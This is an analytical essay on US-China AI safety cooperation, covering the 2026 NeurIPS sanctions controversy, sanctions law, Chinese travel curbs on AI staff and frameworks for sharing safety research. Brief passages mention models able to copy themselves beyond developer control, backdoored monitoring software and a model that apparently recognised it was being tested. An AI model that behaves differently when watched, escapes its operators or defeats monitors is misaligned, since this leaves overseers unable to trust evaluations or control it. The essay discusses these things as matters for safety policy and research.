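Unlike export controls, which depend mainly on what a researcher shares, sanctions depend on who the other person works for, so they can hinder an exchange even when a paper contains nothing secret. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a rule that appeared to bar papers from every organisation under American sanctions. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the organisers apologised and reversed the rule on 27 March. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was tightening control over which AI researchers could go abroad.

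According to KrASIA, about 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, the organisers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, and Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among authors. The conference also matters for safety research because a Chinese student who would not be invited to a private dialogue can present a paper there and meet foreign colleagues.

### The wrong list

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California, so it must obey American sanctions wherever the conference meets. In its 2026 handbook, the foundation said it could not provide services such as "peer review, editing, and publishing" to sanctioned organisations, and linked to a government database of them, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

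The law required a check against a much narrower list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List, kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on it and generally may not deal with them without a licence. Baptista reported for Reuters that Washington often uses the list against militants and drug traffickers, and that earlier NeurIPS rules had excluded only those on it. According to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, it includes about 873 Chinese entities, though few are known for AI research.

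WIRED reports that the linked database also covered the Commerce Department's Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Those lists limit business with the organisations on them but do not cover publishing papers or attending conferences. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes the database as OFAC's own search tool, which would not normally include the Entity List.

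Huawei and SenseTime would have been excluded on either account, because OFAC has a separate list of military-linked companies that includes both. The difference matters more for universities and younger companies. The Entity List includes Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University. It also includes Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the scientists' red lines in 2024, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the meeting where they were signed. If WIRED is right, the rule would have excluded some of the Chinese organisations most involved in safety exchanges. According to The Wire China, it would also have affected collaborators, so a student in Toronto could not have submitted a paper written with a Huawei engineer.

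An automatically generated summary attached to Caixin's early report, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), added to the confusion by describing Huawei, SenseTime and other large companies as being on the SDN List. That cannot be right, because Huawei's researchers regularly presented work at NeurIPS when the conference's rules already excluded organisations on that list.

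The rule also moved the sanctions check to the submission stage. In earlier years the organisers had usually dealt with sanctions case by case after accepting a paper, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, a Taiwanese summary of Caixin's reporting. Checking at submission puts the burden on authors, who may leave out a co-author whose sanctions status is unclear rather than take the risk.

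The correction was not very clear either. By early April, the institutional eligibility section of the NeurIPS (2026) handbook was one line referring readers to "U.S. State Department Guidelines", although the Treasury keeps the SDN List. Even the narrower rule can exclude serious researchers. In 2022 the United States added Sberbank, the Russian bank behind Sber's language models, and Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, to the list.

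### Four days of protest

On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use when deciding promotions. Two more learned societies protested the next day, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large federation with government ties, stopped taking applications for funding to attend the conference. It also said its programmes would not accept 2026 NeurIPS papers as evidence of a scientist's achievements.

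Researchers outside China also objected. WIRED reported that at least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review papers, despite having no link to a listed organisation or a sanctioned country.

NeurIPS apologised later on 27 March. Its *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) blames a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and says the organisers never meant to go beyond their legal obligations. This is believable, since the link covered far more than the law required. But according to WIRED, the organisers had first defended the rule as a legal requirement while they sought further advice. The boycott gave them a strong reason to check the law quickly, though it probably did not change their view of it.

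They also had a lot to lose. In April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the top 50 institutions' contribution to ICLR, another leading AI conference, the South China Morning Post reported. A conference that lost most of its Chinese authors and reviewers would be hard to call the best in the field.

The IEEE, a large American engineering society, had a similar dispute in 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. It was concerned because reviewers see technical work before publication. Huawei employees could still submit papers and attend conferences. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University professor, publicly resigned from two IEEE boards, and the CCF suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early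 June, saying the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

The IEEE's rule had a clearer security purpose, because it limited what Huawei's employees could learn from other people's unpublished work. The NeurIPS rule would mostly have stopped listed companies from sharing their own findings. Both organisations went further than the law required. A conference may be fined heavily for dealing with a sanctioned body, but no regulator will fine it for turning away a researcher who could legally take part, so conferences tend to be too cautious until somebody complains.

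### What lasted, and who is going to Sydney

CAST kept most of its measures after the apology. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* describes a second notice, in which CAST said it would not interfere with anyone's decision to submit a paper. Scholars could still attend with other funding or at their own expense. CAST would still recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier, but a 2026 paper only if the author applied and the relevant national society approved. It left its policy for 2027 open.

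This was milder than the CCF's call for a boycott, but it might still deter a young researcher from submitting. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, because others might consider it "politically incorrect" and their careers could suffer. The scientist also said that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive. Another researcher was still undecided about submitting. Both spoke anonymously and before the May deadline, so their remarks are evidence of the mood that spring but don't show how many papers NeurIPS lost.

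The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta from 9 December, so Chinese attendance is not yet known. The programme does not suggest a full boycott. Liu Tieyan, who heads Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk on 8 December. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he would be the first person working at a mainland university or research institute to give an individual invited talk at the main conference. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Senior figures can usually find money to travel, but students are more likely to depend on grants such as CAST's.

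IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The CCF had downgraded it from the top category to the second, yet Chinese researchers sent more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 percent of the total. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that 669 people from China registered, more than from any other country, but that far fewer seemed to be there. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, largely blamed strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou. A lower grade is a much weaker signal than a call for a boycott, so NeurIPS may have suffered more. The gap in Bremen also suggests that registrations in Sydney may overstate attendance.

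The effect of the March dispute will be hard to separate from a longer decline in cooperation. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that American–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. WIRED had earlier found that researchers from the two countries largely kept working together on NeurIPS papers. These findings can both be true if cooperation held up better at the top conferences than elsewhere. An American professor told The Wire China that colleagues "overreact in order to be on the safe side", and blamed this caution for a shortage of applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities.

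### Papers, editing and teaching under sanctions law

American presidents impose most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In 1988 Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from these powers, and in 1994 it widened the exemption. An American journal may therefore publish a finished paper from Tehran. But OFAC has read the exemption as covering only work that already exists, so it does not protect someone who commissions a new work or substantially changes an existing one. Congress also excluded some export-controlled information from the exemption.

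The limit affected the IEEE in September 2003, when OFAC told it that editing papers by Iranian authors required a licence. OFAC considered even correcting grammar or reordering paragraphs a service to the author. It reversed its position in April 2004. According to The Transmitter, IEEE journals could then continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. It remained unclear whether heavy rewriting and co-authorship were allowed, so publishers and writers sued that autumn. The plaintiffs included Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who wanted to publish a memoir in the United States.

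In December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence, a standing permission that people can use without applying. It allowed ordinary publishing work with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, including co-authorship and substantial editing. The licence covered those countries' universities and research institutes but not their governments. The publishers had argued that the exemption already protected editing, but OFAC did not concede this. The wider freedom to edit and co-write therefore depends on a licence that OFAC could change.

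That licence applies to countries and does not cover organisations on the SDN List. Reviewing a paper for these organisations may still count as a forbidden service, so NeurIPS continues to exclude them. It says its policy matches those of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could at least have said whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption.

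Teaching is harder to fit within the exemption than publishing, because a textbook is complete before anyone buys it, while a teacher answers questions and adapts the lesson to the class. American rules on Iran ban the export of services, and a course can count as a service even when it is free and its contents are public. In January 2014 the online course company Coursera blocked users in Iran for this reason. That March, OFAC allowed American universities to offer Iranians online undergraduate courses in the humanities, social sciences, law and business, along with introductory science and engineering. An advanced course on machine learning still needed its own licence, and most technical teaching on AI safety is at that level.

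The Iran rules are less strict about conferences. Americans may sponsor a conference that Iranians attend in a third country if it is open to the public and not designed for Iranians. An academic from Tehran could therefore attend an American-sponsored public meeting in Sydney, but an American group that invited ten Iranians to a closed safety workshop in Istanbul would probably need a licence.

The rules for North Korea are stricter. A 2016 executive order bans the export of services to the country and blocks dealings with its government, and therefore with its state universities. The US has no such countrywide ban on China. Americans can teach most Chinese researchers without a sanctions licence, though deemed-export rules still limit what they may explain.

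### Permission to leave China

China's restrictions apply to individual travelers. Universities, nuclear institutes and state companies have long controlled foreign travel by important staff, and the government has gradually extended similar controls to private AI companies. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips.

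In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country and not just their rank, according to the article, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not need permission. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had also barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while investigating the company's sale to Meta.

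New exit and entry rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, came into force on 15 September. They let the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export controls and might endanger the country's technological security. 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) describes the rules. It also cites a second Bloomberg report, that officials had begun telling some leading AI figures that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. The purpose was reportedly to keep sensitive knowledge from reaching other countries.

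The evidence for these measures varies in quality:

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | 2025 | Press report based on unnamed people |
| Approval for leading AI staff at private companies | Reported May 2026 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources; the industry ministry did not comment |
| Power to stop people who might endanger technological security | In force from 15 September 2026 | State Council rules |
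| Approval for some spouses and children | Reported late September 2026 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources; no official confirmation |

Many outlets repeated the Bloomberg reports without adding independent evidence. The Hong Kong-founded Sing Tao (星島日報) found its own source, an unnamed executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company. The executive said they had needed strict approval for years, even to visit Hong Kong, but that relatives could still travel freely and children could apply to study abroad. This supports the report about staff and suggests that the rule on families does not yet apply to everyone. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, adds that officials expect to add more names to the list and that nobody has published clear criteria for who is on it.

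Uncertainty about the criteria may itself discourage engineers from asking to travel. Engineers who ask to attend a safety workshop tell the authorities which foreigners they want to meet, and a refusal might affect later requests. The Straits Times article suggests that ambitious engineers may also leave China earlier, before they become important enough to need permission.

The approvals most affect people who build frontier models, whom safety exchanges already had trouble attracting. There is no evidence that travel approval explains DeepSeek's absence from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and staff from Alibaba, which Bloomberg also named, did contribute. But if company engineers can rarely travel, foreigners will depend even more on university scholars to explain how Chinese developers work.

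### When a visit becomes dangerous

Some exchanges carry a more serious risk than refused travel permission, because in some countries people can be detained over a visit. The American and Iranian science academies learned this during an exchange that began around 2000, two decades after their governments broke off diplomatic relations. Hundreds of scientists took part, mostly in workshops on subjects with little military value, such as earthquakes, water and food safety.

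Glenn Schweitzer, who ran the programme for the American academies, was in Tehran in December 2008 to plan further work when security officials questioned him at length. He had travelled as a guest of Iranian scientists, but their invitation could not bind the security services. The exchanges covered harmless subjects and the academies on both sides knew each other well, but this did not protect him either. The American academies then suspended visits to Iran. Exchanges later resumed, some of them in third countries.

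Other scholars fared much worse. Iran arrested Xiyue Wang, a Princeton history student doing archival research, in 2016 and held him for more than three years. It had also arrested Omid Kokabee, an Iranian physicist studying in Texas, during a visit home in 2011. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for cooperating with a hostile government, and he said he was being punished for refusing to do military research. Local scientists like Kokabee can be in more danger from an exchange than foreign ones, because they have no embassy to help them and their contact with foreigners can become evidence against them.

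Researchers also face danger in open countries. In October 2018 American agents arrested Masoud Soleimani, an Iranian stem-cell scientist, when he landed on his way to a research visit at the Mayo Clinic. Prosecutors accused him of trying to have biological material taken to Iran without a licence. The United States released him in December 2019 in exchange for Wang. In The Wire China, American scientists also mention the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese descent. Ren Mengye of New York University said people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

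An organiser can reduce some of these risks by getting assurances from the security ministry as well as the host university, and by leaving dual nationals off the visiting team if the host country does not recognise their second passport. Local participants should also decide whether organisers publish their names. AI safety may be more dangerous to discuss than earthquakes, because a conversation about how a model breaks into computers can look like espionage to a security officer.

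### Ways around the restrictions

Researchers usually avoid the two governments' visa offices by meeting in a third country, as the Iranian and American academies did for a workshop on water conservation in Tunis in 2002. But American sanctions apply to American citizens and organisations everywhere, and Chinese researchers who need approval to travel need it for any destination. Participants may also have trouble getting visas from the third country, as the Chinese researchers who missed Bremen did. IJCAI's organisers are discussing arrangements to help more Chinese participants take part in the 2027 meeting in Kyoto.

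Some researchers want NeurIPS to move its foundation out of the United States. This would exempt the foundation from most American sanctions rules, but American reviewers and area chairs would still have to follow them. The conference would have to avoid assigning them papers by anyone on the SDN List, which is difficult when reviewing is anonymous.

Online meetings need no visas, and a remote talk may not need exit approval. They also protect visitors from arrest, though not the local participants, who have to assume that someone may be recording. The law treats a video call much like a meeting in person, so an online course for Iranians still counts as a service, and an engineer can still release controlled technology on a call. The larger drawback is the loss of informal conversation, such as the talk over meals that helped the Syracuse team and its North Korean partners.

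Delegates chosen by the state have little trouble getting permission to travel, because the government wants them to go. They may also have better access to officials when they return, as some Soviet scientists did. But foreign hosts can't pick the person who knows most about a problem, and may get someone the government chose mainly because it trusts them. Junior engineers are unlikely to be chosen, although they often run the safety tests. Organisers can ask for specialists by name, but if the government sends someone else, they have to decide whether that person is still worth meeting.

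## Which safety research rivals could do together

Even with the permits and visas to meet, researchers from rival countries have to decide what they can safely work on together. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to answer that question. The group of 22 includes Yoshua Bengio and two staff members of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, so several of them have a stake in cooperation. They assess only how much harm each kind of cooperation could do and leave its benefits to later research.

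### Four risks and four areas

The authors consider four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. It could help a rival catch up, if the rival learns more than its partner or gains resources it lacked. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, to estimate how much damage an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a power grid, researchers would need to know the grid's weak points. Finally, it could let a partner do deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

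They apply these tests to four areas where people had already begun or proposed cooperation. Verification checks claims about an AI system or its computers. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the software and computing power that safety experiments need. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
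|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for rivals to work on together because writing them mostly means recording what all the participants already know. The main danger is political: governments could use standard-setting to favour their own companies, as they have before. Verification is nearly as suitable because it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Designers of an AI check could likewise limit it to properties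 that both sides know about in advance.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a military system, although a partner on the same cluster might notice. Rivals can also learn from evaluations how to get better results from a model. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

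These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not score past projects, define how much risk counts as "moderate" or report how much they disagreed. No area is rated worse than moderate on any test, perhaps because they chose areas that others already considered suitable. They say that governments need not avoid the two harder areas. A rating for a whole area can hide large differences between projects, and sometimes between two versions of the same project.

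### Checking the computing power behind a training run

Suppose that two governments agree to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A developer declares a run that lasted 100 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. An inspector could estimate the total as

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds × share of capacity used.

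If the chips had run at full capacity, they would have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the developer used only 40 percent of their capacity, the total was about 0.7 × 10²⁶, and the developer did not have to report it. The inspector can count chips and days but can't tell whether the run crossed the threshold without knowing how efficiently the developer uses its chips, which is a trade secret.

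A method for checking the total would not in itself make anyone's AI more capable. But the efficiency figure would help a rival by showing how much room for improvement its own engineers had. Inspectors inside the data centre might also see its security systems, and a partner who helped write the monitoring software could leave a hidden way to fake compliance.

A different design removes much of this risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could give an inspector a yes or no on whether a run had met agreed requirements, without revealing exact figures such as its efficiency. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws, so that a backdoor would be harder to hide.

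The yes-or-no answer covers only the chips the developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer can spread a large run over many small sites, and that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Governments would therefore also have to look for hidden computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspect sites and checking data centres during construction for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. Such visits would bring back the exposure the hardware was meant to avoid. So building the tool together is much less risky than using it to enforce an agreement.

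### A joint test for help with biological weapons

Casper and Mindermann recommend uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to a model. In a joint study, American and Chinese testers might give biologists tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, let half of them use the model, and see which half does better.

The study would do little to advance AI in general, but it could help the rival. The testers would need to get the best possible performance from the model, and the same techniques could improve other models. A government that wanted an AI system for weapons work could use the test to measure its progress. The choice of tasks might reveal what each country's experts know about the hardest steps. American export rules might require a licence to share some of the answers. A visiting tester with privileged access could also keep dangerous answers or tamper with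 the model.

Most of these risks shrink if each country tests its own models with its own questions. The partners would agree beforehand on how many people to recruit, how to score them and how large a difference should count as dangerous, then exchange only their conclusions. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this would be coordination on a protocol rather than collaboration on an evaluation. But each side would have to trust the other's result. A developer could pick questions it knew its model couldn't help with, then report that the model gave no help.

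Casper and Mindermann describe a double-blind arrangement that would make this kind of cheating harder. A Chinese team, for example, could test an American model without seeing its weights, and the developer could not see which tests the team ran. They think such systems are possible, although much of the engineering remains to be done. Even if the system worked perfectly, the Chinese team would learn how much biological knowledge the model contained, which the US government might consider the most sensitive information of all.

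### Two lists of topics

In May 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a list of topics for unofficial dialogues. IAPS chose topics that countries could discuss with little risk of leaking technical knowledge or clues about their progress. The list is more specific than the four areas in the later paper, and it divides evaluations by what they test for.

Some tests measure a model's offensive abilities, such as designing a pathogen, while others measure evasive ones, such as copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. For both, testers often prompt or retrain the model to bring the ability out. A rival could use what it learned from an offensive test to make a weapon, but would have little use for a model that escapes its own operators. IAPS would therefore let experts share technical details of tests for evasive abilities but not offensive ones. It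 admits that tests of whether a model can act alone could also help engineers build better agents.

The list also includes safety research that seems unlikely to make a model more useful. Some of it studies how AI systems behave when they interact, which matters because even simple trading programs contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets. Other work aims to keep a model from seeking power or to detect when it is behaving abnormally. But participants can reveal sensitive information without discussing any method. If an engineer mentions that a company has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may guess that the company's next model is close to posing that danger.

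Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, instead looked for subjects on which the two countries already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from government bodies and companies. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages, picked out 430 passages, and labelled each by the risk or policy it discussed. Two authors then independently judged how much the countries' views overlapped, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

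| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of interested groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; models that nobody can explain | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
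| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Two countries can name the same research topic but have different concerns about it. In American documents, the concern was whether AI would make a biological or chemical weapon easier to build than it already was with the internet. A Chinese state think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a 2024 safety standard and removed the mention from a later draft.

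Some of the findings are also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the analysis relied heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. In 2024 the researchers found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models escaping human control. They would probably find much more today, since TC260's latest framework discusses the danger at length. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently different people labelled the passages, so the line between "strong" and "moderate" is uncertain.

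The two lists lead to different advice about weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues want the governments to discuss which national security dangers developers should test for and how to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. IAPS was writing for unofficial meetings, where nobody has the authority to decide which secrets to share. The two sets of advice are compatible if officials handle weapons and scientists handle evasion, although the officials would need scientists' help.

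Neither list ranks topics by how much cooperation on them would reduce danger. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground may not be where dialogue would do the most good. Kimmel did ask about value in a poll based partly on their topics, described in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, but only 13 people took part.

The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic about what rivals can share. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would gain from sharing widely. Casper and Mindermann kept the phrase in 2026 and compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete. They count some risk evaluations among these areas, although the paper they cite gives more cautious ratings. Bengio and Mindermann also helped write that paper, so the Consensus is not independent support for it. The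 aircraft comparison works well for accidents, since a crash makes passengers nervous about flying with anyone, but less well for weapons tests, because neither manufacturer has to worry that the other's government will use its safety data in a war.

### Working in parallel

Some proposals from 2026 avoid joint research almost entirely. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that government specialists meet regularly to explain how they test models and reduce the dangers they find. The agenda would cover hacking, weapons and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would offer anything in return for action by the other. The talks would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models. They could cover ways to make open-weight models safer, but the Americans would not press China to stop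 releasing them.

MacCarthy and Schonander were responding to more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, the former White House technology official, hoped for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wanted the governments to define red lines and set up a way to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander think such commitments require trust that does not yet exist, and they advise the governments not to aim even for shared norms. A norm could still develop if both governments adopted the same practice for their own reasons. They think this happened in 2024, when Biden and Xi said that humans should control nuclear weapons.

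Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer regardless of what the other did, and the two would keep points of contact for sharing warnings and good practice. Specialists could discuss tests for abilities as sensitive as discovering new pathogens, but would keep to general methods if the details became too risky. He also expects the United States to learn from China, whose regulators have registered and tested models for years without slowing the industry much. He would welcome a binding agreement as a bonus, and accepts that parallel work may not be enough.

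The official plans closely resemble these two designs. Besides the exchange on testing, Bessent expects the governments to compare ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American government scheduled the first talks for November 2026. The talks were still upcoming on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel.

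Parallel work removes most opportunities for sabotage, because neither side has to run the other's code. But it is poorly suited to verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider easiest to share. A country can write a good test for deception on its own, but its rival is unlikely to trust a monitoring tool it had no part in developing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also argues that verification technology favours collaboration, because every country gains when all of them adopt the same standard. The lack of shared tools may not matter while there is no agreement to verify, but if the governments later want one, they may have to negotiate it before the tools exist.

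Excluding access to models also affects the two countries unequally, since many leading Chinese models can be downloaded and the best American ones cannot. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In an exchange of best practice, the Chinese side would therefore have to accept more claims without being able to check them.

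### Safety work that made better products

All these proposals assume that people can tell in advance which research is safe to share, and the history of training on human feedback gives reason for doubt. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's preferences, with the aim of making systems pursue the goals people actually had. They tested it on simulated robots and video games. Five years later OpenAI used the same basic method to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT. A panel rating the idea in 2017 might well have called its effect on capability "minimal". IAPS mentions a less familiar case, in which research on how models work internally, done partly for safety, seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

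Supporters of cooperation can answer that researchers should choose methods with few such side effects, as IAPS recommends, and accept a small gain in capability for a large gain in safety, as Sheehan does. That is sensible, but nobody can measure whether a model has become 25 percent safer, let alone predict it before the research begins. A better answer is that a rival could read about the 2017 method anyway, so refusing to discuss it at a meeting would not have delayed anyone for long. That argument doesn't apply to unpublished methods, which a company can't take back once it has explained them.

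Verification research carries a different risk. To design a monitor that a rival cannot fool, engineers have to look for every way of fooling it, and their notes could reveal the weaknesses of real chips. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this problem and point to designs that do not depend on the details of a particular chip. Engineers could also work together on old chips that neither country still relies on, then adapt the results to newer ones at home. Chinese companies might still suspect that a partly American device contains a kill switch, as Pakistani officials suspected of American warhead locks.

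### Whether the safest topics matter least

A topic may be safe to share because it matters little. Protocols carry the least risk because they contain nothing new. Siddiqui and colleagues found the strongest agreement on reliability and information for users, which companies have commercial reasons to work on anyway. Biological weapons are among the hardest subjects to share research on, and the need to share it is growing. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights.

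One reply is that familiar methods could still prevent a good deal of harm, since companies often fail to use them. Two regulators with a common protocol could at least ask their companies the same questions, although each would also need to require its companies to answer.

Tests for evasion are a better counterexample, because their risk is fairly low and their value is high. According to Casper and Mindermann, when the British group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour. A Chinese laboratory with an equally capable model would face the same difficulty. A test that models could not recognise would help both countries, and it is hard to see how either could use it against the other.

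*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested reason for talking, held by some former American officials, that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This may reassure sceptics in Congress, but it is the same leak of information that IAPS warns about, with the United States benefiting. Chinese officials can also read the article, and may respond by sending people who know less.

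*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the strongest case for sharing important research. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share methods that would prevent it, even when other cooperation fails. The argument is persuasive about accidents, but a government that trusts its AI to obey will also give it more to do, including in its armed forces.
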